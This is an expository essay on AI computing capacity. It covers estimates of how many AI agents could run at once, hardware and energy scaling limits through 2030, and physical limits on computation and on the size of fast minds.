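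Changing the weights isn't always necessary. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares training methods with methods that only change the model's instructions or compress its context. The best method depended on what had changed in the world. Training by trial and error during use was best for updating the model's knowledge, but unreliable feedback could disrupt the training.

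There is also a practical reason to leave the weights unchanged. Before companies rely on a model, people test it, try to break it and sign off on it, and their approval covers only the weights they tested. A model that changed its weights every night would need new safety tests each time. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing this certification is a bigger drawback of changing the weights than the computing required.

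Park (2026) argues in *Position* that language models won't reach general intelligence without something like the memory that the hippocampus provides in people. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can store an event after a single exposure, while habits and skills build up through repetition. Training a language model is more like building a habit, since one example barely changes the weights. Park argues that planning and reasoning at a human level need both kinds of memory.

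That's a fair description of training, but it understates what a model can do with information in its context. A model can read a fact once, use it straight away and save it to a file word for word, which is more than most people can do. But the experiments with twenty facts suggest that developers can't yet reliably turn a model's stored experiences into lasting skill. Brains do this gradually as memories pass from the hippocampus to the cortex.

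### How people extend their own memory

People have been adding to their memories for thousands of years. Writing lets us store far more than we can remember, and libraries and search engines help us find it again. Institutions extend memory further. The doctors in a hospital can together apply what thousands of earlier doctors learned, though none of them knows all of it. So Deutsch is right that people can add storage much as machines can.

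People can keep notes in a notebook, but they can't enlarge their working memory, and anything they read from the notebook still has to pass through it. A model's context isn't quite the same as working memory, because a model can have a million tokens in its context and still lose track of which cup a ball is under. But engineers can enlarge the context, and the model can use any token in it without looking it up first.

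Machines can also rely less on learning because they reread so quickly. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 52 hours to read a million tokens, so people have to learn a project's history rather than reread it before each decision. A model can reread all of it every time, as long as the record fits in its context. An agent that added a million tokens a day would fill a million-token context in one day, and after a year it would have 365 times as much material as it could take in at once. It would then need to know what to look for in its records, as an experienced employee does, but its weights would hold none of that year's experience.

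## How many AI systems could run at once

Every running copy of a model needs memory for its own context, so longer contexts leave room for fewer copies on the same chips. People use one of two methods to estimate how many AI systems could run at once. They divide the number of tokens the chips can generate per second by the number one worker would need, or they count how many sessions fit in the chips' memory and treat each session as a worker.

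### From chips to workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI used tokens to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run:

1. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. It used about 44 percent of this, or 480,000 chips' worth, to run models.
2. Chips that run language models wait for data much of the time, so Epoch AI assumed they would achieve only 5 to 30 percent of their rated speed. That gives about 10^25 FLOP per day.
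3. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably used 50 to 300 billion weights for each token, or 100 to 600 billion FLOP. The chips could therefore write 10 to 100 trillion tokens per day.
4. As a check, ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as many again for programs that use the model directly, that makes 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.
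5. Someone who thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion by this gives 80 million workers.

The last step assumes that a token from GPT-5 does as much work as a token's worth of human thought. Epoch AI therefore tried another conversion, based on METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so it would need 800,000 to 8 million for a day's work. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2.4 million to 24 million human workers. Epoch AI combined the two conversions and got a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

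The table adds some other conversions. In every row, OpenAI has the same chips and the same 10^25 FLOP per day.

| What counts as one worker's day | Amount per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a finished 1,000-word report | 1,300 tokens | 14 billion |
| Talking for eight hours | 96,000 tokens | 200 million |
| Thinking in words for eight hours | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Eight hours of METR tasks, if GPT-5 needs few tokens | 800,000 tokens | 24 million |
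| The same, if it needs many | 8 million tokens | 2.4 million |
| Running a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s for 24 hours | 9 × 10^19 FLOP | 100,000 |

The estimated number of AI systems that could run at once changes by a factor of more than 100,000 depending on the conversion used, far more than it would from any plausible error in counting the chips. The METR conversion is probably the most useful because it compares finished pieces of work, but it covers only software tasks that the model can do.

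Seven million workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but well under 1 percent of the world's workforce. The leading AI companies had only around 10,000 employees between them, so OpenAI could have had hundreds of digital workers for each of them. (Whether that many would speed up research depends on how well they could divide it up.)

### Why training hardware can run so many copies

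Steinhardt's forecast assumed that a company would run a model on the chips that had trained it. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, because the chips also have to work out how to change the weights. So in the time it took to train the model, the same chips could run it on about three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. In the next 100 days, the same chips could process 45 trillion tokens, or 5.2 million per second. That is enough for about 620,000 copies thinking at 380 words per minute. The size of the model doesn't affect the number of copies, because a model twice as large needs twice as many chips both to train in 100 days and to run. Training on more tokens in the same time raises the number.

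This calculation is too generous in one way, because writing text uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than training does. It also assumes that the model needs no more tokens than a person would for the same work. If it needed 100 times as many, the 620,000 copies would do the work of 6,200 people.

A company can also run its AI systems on chips beyond those it uses for training. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated from the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A company whose model could do well-paid work could outbid most other users for the rest, unless a government stopped it or the company didn't trust other companies' machines with its model's weights.

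### How much the newest chips could write

Also in May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the output of all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These 3.4 million chips, enough for about 48,000 racks, provided roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed that they all ran Kimi K2.6, that each answer was 1,000 tokens long, and that every user got at least 35 tokens per second. The right-hand column below shows the largest number of users the chips could serve at once, calculated by dividing the world's output by 35.

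| Length of input | Tokens written per second | Users at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

Longer inputs require more processing and larger KV caches, which change the result by a factor of 40 even with the same chips and model.

The estimate in the bottom row is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI treated every request as new text. Agents mostly reread cached text, which takes up memory but needs little new processing, so it makes sense to base an estimate for agents on memory.

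### How many agents fit in memory

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises an estimate that Epoch AI published in October 2026. The estimate starts with high-bandwidth memory because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips they could supply, and multiplied that figure by the number of agents one such chip could run at once.

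The result was 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models of the time. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If the same hardware ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model, it could support about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

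These figures assume that all the chips run agents, but companies also need chips for training and experiments. Delays in building data centres could also mean that some chips aren't yet switched on. The estimate counts hours, and agents often get more done in an hour than people do. Running each agent even faster would reduce the number that could run at once, which is one reason Dean expected a single company to run only about a million copies at 50 times human speed.

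A test by the company Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can serve at once without falling below a set speed. The test replays recorded programming sessions, including the pauses while an agent waits for its tools. According to NVIDIA, requests range from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average about 27,000.

Forkast reports that a rack of GB300 chips could run 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second each, based on a test with DeepSeek V4 Pro. That comes to about 11 watts per agent, less than the 17 watts Chirimuuta gives for a brain. This doesn't make the chips as efficient as a brain, because a DeepSeek V4 Pro agent can't do everything a person can.

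### Supply is growing quickly

FLOP/s is a poor measure of how many agents a chip can run, because memory is often the limit. Li therefore introduced the Inference Performance Index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index estimates how many agents' requests a chip can handle at once, accounting for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this index, one GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s, Nvidia's best chip of the previous generation.

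Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to AI chip sales. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, with a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 5.1. Raw computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, grew only 2.6-fold. Nvidia's newest chips, including the GB200 and GB300, account for most of the difference. They provided about 73 percent of the capacity to run agents but only half of the raw computing power.

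The index is calculated rather than measured. When Epoch AI checked it with a newer Kimi model, K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, the growth rate would still be right. But the advantage of new chips over old ones depends heavily on the test. In a test with much shorter contexts than the index assumes, Artificial Analysis found that GB300s could run about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s.

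Capacity will probably grow more slowly from now on. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, to handle only 2.2 times as many agents as a GB300. The raw computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

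### Demand is growing faster

In a May 2026 study, Epoch AI projected that the number of tokens the world could produce with a model of fixed size would grow 3.4-fold per year, while the number that people and programs used was growing about tenfold per year. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, and the newsletter Exponential View put the total for all companies at about 5 billion. Both figures probably include input tokens as well as output tokens.

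If demand grows tenfold per year and supply 3.4-fold, demand roughly triples relative to supply every year. Even if the world started with five times the capacity it needed, it would use up the surplus in about 18 months.

Programmers alone could use up a lot of capacity. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million written tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly let some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million written tokens from Kimi K2.6. About 14 million programmers worldwide used AI every day. If all of them used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. With the longest contexts, the chips in Epoch AI's study could supply only 500 million per second.

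The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how many of the tokens came from small models. Prices also fell during the period, which encouraged people to use more tokens. Better software can produce the same quality of answer with a smaller model, so a tenfold rise in tokens doesn't necessarily require ten times as much hardware.

### What a shortage means for "on demand"

When there aren't enough chips, companies have to raise prices or ration access. Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at busy times and encouraged them to use its models when demand was lower. Epoch AI expects the largest models to go to customers who can earn the most with them, such as programmers, while everyone else moves to smaller ones. Small models are improving so quickly that everyday users might still be able to do everything they do with AI now.

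A single customer can still start a thousand more agents within seconds by paying for them, but not all customers can do this at once. Until new chips arrive, extra agents for one customer mean fewer agents, slower answers or smaller models for others. An AI company that wants more copies for its own research likewise has to take chips from paying users.

There could also be too many chips. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20 percent of the hardware in their estimate served paying customers at October 2026 prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading AI companies' revenue kept growing fivefold per year, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If prices keep falling at their recent pace, the same work will bring in much less. But there will be a glut if customers can't find enough useful work for the agents.

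### What a human-equivalent can do

All these estimates count workers, so it matters whether an agent can do a worker's job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on its general index of AI capabilities. *Our latest work* reports that none of the six met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The tasks came from only one organisation, but they were the kind of desk research and writing that people usually have in mind when they talk about digital workers.

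Results on freelance work are similar. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents projects that clients had paid professionals to do, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with the professional's. Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the test came out. Progress has been rapid, but running a million copies of Fable 5 would mostly finish the same 15.8 percent of projects sooner.

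An agent can also do the work of many people on some tasks and less than one person's work on others. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that 6.8 million digital employees could produce as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people. It finds that they are no faster than people at tasks that require clicking through ordinary desktop software. Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 73 percent of these tasks, roughly the same as humans, but agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

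A human-equivalent is therefore best understood as a rate of work on a particular task. Seven million human-equivalents can do as much of that task per day as seven million people, but they can't necessarily replace seven million employees, because most jobs also include tasks that agents can't do.

The number of agents that people can use depends on the share of work that agents can't do. Suppose agents can do 80 percent of the work in a typical office job. Someone who spent all day on the other 20 percent could keep four human-equivalents busy, so the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States could use 400 million. If agents could do only half the work, these workers could use 100 million, which is below the low end of Li and Bye's estimate. At 95 percent, they could use 1.9 billion.

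## How far hardware can grow

The number of AI systems that can run in 2030 and the speed of each depend on how long manufacturers can keep improving chips and making more of them.

### Why clock rates stopped rising

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip was doubling every year. Ten years later he revised this to every two years, the usual form of Moore's law. The law describes what engineers have managed to do, and nothing in physics guarantees that they will go on doing it.

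For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974:

1. Engineers make every part of a transistor 30 percent smaller. It then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip.
2. They lower the voltage by 30 percent to match.
3. Each transistor switches in 30 percent less time, so the chip's clock can run about 40 percent faster.
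4. The power a transistor uses is proportional to CV²f. C is its capacitance, or how much charge it takes to change the voltage, V is the voltage and f is the clock rate. C falls by 30 percent, V² falls by half and f rises by 40 percent, so each transistor uses half as much power. The chip has twice as many transistors, so its total power stays the same.

Dennard scaling ended around 2005. A transistor turns on when the voltage passes a threshold. To keep lowering the voltage, engineers also had to lower the threshold, which let more current leak through transistors that were supposed to be off. When leakage became too large, voltages almost stopped falling. At a constant voltage, twice as many transistors with a 40 percent faster clock would use about twice as much power. Processors had already reached about 100 watts, which Horowitz (2014) gives as the limit for a cheap heatsink and a fan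 quiet enough for an office.

Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock rates and used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, runs at 1.83 GHz, slower than many home computers of 2005. If clock rates had kept rising by 40 percent every two years, they would now be about 30 times higher.

### Faster chips and more chips

Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year, after inflation. Epoch AI puts the range at 36 to 66 percent. Performance per dollar barely improved before mid-2024, then jumped when companies switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the GB200 and GB300.

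Energy efficiency has improved more slowly. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, report that the number of operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and has doubled about every 2.7 years since.

The world's total AI computing power has grown much faster than either, because companies keep buying more chips. It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and by January 2026 had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 machines, likewise found that the computing used for training grew mainly because the supercomputers got larger.

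| What is growing | Growth per year | Does it speed up a single train of thought? |
|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | Almost none since 2005 | It would |
| Operations per joule | 29% | Not directly |
| Performance per dollar | 49% | Only if it comes from faster memory or connections |
| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5-fold | No, if it comes from more chips |
| Total HBM speed of chips sold | 4.0- to 4.5-fold | Only the part that comes from faster memory on each chip |

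(The last figure is from Epoch AI.)

Adding chips beyond a certain number doesn't make one copy of a model run faster, and using a more powerful chip may not either. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016, mostly because it does more arithmetic at once. Very little of the gain comes from a faster clock.

The table also shows roughly how much of the growth depends on spending. If the computing power sold rises 2.5-fold per year and a dollar buys 49 percent more each year, then spending must be rising about 1.7-fold per year. With constant spending, the computing power sold each year would grow about sevenfold in five years, instead of nearly a hundredfold.

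### The case for growth until 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, argues that present trends will probably last until the end of the decade. The computation used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold per year since 2010. If this continues, the largest models of 2030 will take about 10^29 FLOP to train, 1,000 times as much as the largest models of 2025 did. The biggest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to do that much arithmetic.

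The report identifies no single obstacle that would clearly stop this growth. Companies had already planned the next generation of clusters, and they could pay for the hardware if their revenue kept tripling every year. Several data centres can share a training run, so no one site has to supply all the power. According to the report, the most likely causes of a slowdown are a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

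The report also assumes that more computing will keep making models more useful. It gives proving a substantial new theorem without help as one example of a task on which AI had shown little progress. Models did this many times in 2026, so the report was too cautious on that point.

Data centre construction has kept up so far. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026 the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028 (Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*). If no other site beats Hyperion by then, the record's growth will have slowed to a doubling about every 11 months.

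The growth of training runs can't continue at this rate for long after 2030, even if everything goes well. *AI in 2030* projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.3-fold per year, about half as fast as the largest training runs. Those runs used about 2.5 percent of the stock in 2025, so after five or six years a single run would need every AI chip in the world.

### Memory and chip factories

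An AI chip has three main parts: logic dies that do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging that joins them. Packaging shortages limited production in late 2024, and memory shortages limited it through 2025.

In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies (Epoch AI). AI companies can get more logic dies by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. But they already buy nearly all the HBM, so to get more they have to wait for manufacturers to build more capacity.

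Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52 percent of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while logic dies stayed at about 13 percent. It also estimates that spending on components grew by about $30 billion in 2025, with HBM accounting for $20 billion of that. Companies were buying more chips, and newer chips each had more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200.

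Logic dies could run short later. If AI's demand for them doubled every year, it would equal all of 2025's output by 2028. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects that by 2030 the tightest limit will be the supply of machines for printing the finest circuits, which are made by the Dutch company ASML (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*). New factories for memory or logic take years to build, so manufacturers have to guess demand well in advance, and they lose a lot of money if they guess too high.

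### Power

By the end of 2025, AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's Venkat Somala and colleagues. Patel expected the United States alone to add about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026, and he didn't think power would stop American growth.

The price of electricity is a minor problem. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of what the chip cost in 2023. AI companies can therefore afford to pay far more than most customers for power, including from their own gas turbines or from solar panels with batteries. Getting enough generators and grid connections in time is harder. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and *AI in 2030* projects that the largest training runs will need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, an output that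 only the largest power stations reach. It also says that anything beyond a few gigawatts might prove unmanageable by then.

The report seems to have underestimated AI's total power use. In one of its calculations, AI data centres use 10 terawatt-hours in 2023, and this doubles every year until it reaches 2.4 percent of the world's electricity in 2030. On that path they would have used at most 40 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of less than 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI later estimated their capacity at 30 gigawatts, which implies much higher use even if a lot of it was idle.

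The report cites forecasts that AI's power use will grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. Starting from 30 gigawatts, it would reach 230 to 960 gigawatts by the end of 2030, compared with an average of about 3,000 gigawatts for the whole world. The lower figure looks achievable, but the higher one would mean adding 480 gigawatts in 2030 alone.

### Money

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle used to spend less on buildings and equipment than they took in as cash from operations. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that their combined spending would exceed that cash in the third quarter of the year (*AI data centers*). When that happens, companies have to borrow, sell shares or use up their savings to keep growing, so they depend much more on what investors think.

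Investors then became more nervous. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that an index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters (2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and possible delays to data centres.

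A fall in share prices doesn't immediately stop construction. Patel says that a large part of Google's spending in 2026 was for later years, including deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. If investors stay pessimistic, most of the effect will therefore come from 2028 onwards. Investors may also change their minds. In late 2025, shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent computing power to OpenAI, fell because people doubted that OpenAI could pay, but the fear faded after OpenAI raised $110 billion.

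According to Epoch AI's figures, companies spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, growth of 1.7-fold per year would bring spending to more than $3 trillion a year by the end of 2030. That is about a tenth of the American economy of 2025, and it doesn't include buildings or power. Companies could justify this if AI was doing a large share of the world's desk work by then, but not if it was merely very useful. Cost therefore seems the most likely reason for growth to slow before 2030. Until then, memory seems to be the tightest physical shortage.

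### The energy cost of a calculation

The laws of physics set much higher limits, and most of them won't matter this decade. One of these limits comes from a principle that Rolf Landauer of IBM published in 1961. When a computer erases a bit, the information has to go somewhere. If the computer doesn't keep it, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum heat per erased bit is

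E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

An H100 uses 700 watts to do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation. That is enough energy to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum. Real chips can't get close to the minimum, because a transistor that used so little energy would constantly flip by accident.

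Ho and colleagues therefore estimated how efficient chips of the present type could become:

1. A transistor that switches reliably needs at least 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum.
2. One operation on 4-bit numbers takes between 30 and 3,000 switches.
3. The chip also has to charge the wires between transistors, which often takes more energy than the switching.
4. Together these give a middle estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, equivalent to about 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations.

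The estimated limit on chip efficiency is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100, though the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach this limit in the mid-2040s.

Other types of hardware could go further. A computer doesn't have to erase anything if it can run every step backwards. Charles Bennett of IBM showed in 1973 that any computation can work this way, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for computation itself. Engineers have built small reversible circuits, but Ho and colleagues left them out because they would need a very different kind of chip.

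### Brains and chips compared

A brain uses about 20 watts. Its energy per operation depends on how much computing it does, which is uncertain, so the table uses the low end, middle and high end of Carlsmith's range.

| Assumed computing in the brain | Brain's energy per operation | Compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^-12 joules | The H100 is about 3 times as efficient |
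| 10^15 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^-14 joules | The brain is 35 times as efficient |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^-16 joules | The brain is 3,500 times as efficient |

On the middle assumption, one H100 does as much arithmetic as a brain but uses 35 times as much power. Newer chips are closer to the brain's efficiency. The 72-chip rack that Epoch AI describes draws roughly 120 kilowatts, which works out to about 1.7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, 8 times what the brain uses. The comparison favors the rack, because its operations use less precise numbers. If chips ever reached Ho and colleagues' middle estimate of the limit on their efficiency, they would be about six times as efficient as a brain.

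These figures are for a chip that is always busy, but a chip running a language model is idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. They also depend on counting a brain's signals as FLOPs. Thagard is right that the material affects how much energy thinking takes, but on the middle assumption the difference costs little. At the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that Ho and colleagues assume, an H100 uses about $1.70 of electricity a day, and a brain's 20 watts would cost 5 cents.

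### The ultimate laptop

Energy also limits speed. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system's average energy limits how many distinct states it can pass through per second. Flipping a bit means moving to a distinct state, so a computer with energy E can perform at most

2E / (πħ)

simple operations per second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. It doesn't matter how the computer is built. If engineers divide the energy among twice as many switches, each switch works half as fast and the total stays the same.

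In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculated the limits for an imaginary laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass became usable energy, it would have 9 × 10^16 joules and could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second on about 2 × 10^31 bits. But its memory would be at hundreds of millions of degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in 10 billion went wrong, removing the errors would release 4 × 10^26 watts, about as much as the Sun emits.

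Lloyd's figure for a computer made of ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and the bits changed 10^15 times per second, as fast as the forces between nuclei and electrons allow, the computer would perform 10^40 operations per second. That is roughly 10^20 times as many as one of today's chips performs, even counting every switch of every transistor. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but the gap shows that any physical limits computers are now close to apply only to a particular kind of chip.

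### How far apart the parts of a mind can be

The speed of light is the one fundamental limit that already matters. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a mind that takes one step of thinking per microsecond can be at most 300 metres across if every part has to receive a signal from every other part at each step. At one step per millisecond, it can be up to 300 kilometres across. These distances halve if each part also has to wait for a reply. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that a mind the size of the Earth could take only about 25 such steps per second.

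The speed of light hardly affects brains, because they are small and nerve signals are so much slower than light. Signals can take up to 100 milliseconds to get from one part of the brain to another. A mind organised in the same way but running a million times faster would have only 100 nanoseconds for the same exchange, so it would have to fit within 30 metres, the distance light travels in that time.

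When several chips run a language model together, they have to combine their results many times per token, about 320 times for Llama 3 70B. If a company divided each layer between two data centres 300 kilometres apart, those exchanges alone would take at least 320 milliseconds per token, so the model could write only about three tokens per second. If each data centre instead had a complete copy of the model, the copies could run at full speed and exchange messages only occasionally.

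A mind larger than these distances therefore has to think more slowly as a whole or split into parts that work mostly independently. Sandberg (1999) reaches the same conclusion in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* and expects very fast systems to be small or modular. The parts of a modular mind could think extremely fast while decisions involving the whole mind take much longer, as in a company whose offices communicate by letter.

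Fast minds should be compact, but compact machines are hard to cool. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a sphere that cools only by radiating heat from its surface at 3,600 kelvin, about the highest temperature molecules can survive. If the sphere produced 100 watts of heat per cubic centimetre, as a solid block of today's processors might, its radius could be no more than 29 centimetres. At the power density of a brain, the radius could be up to 2 kilometres.

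Pumping coolant through the machine helps remove heat, but the pipes take up space and push the parts further apart. Running the machine more slowly also helps. A reversible computer running at 3 percent of full speed would give off a thousandth of the heat, so it would do about 30 times as many operations per joule. Where energy or cooling is the limit, running slowly could let such a machine do much more computation in total.
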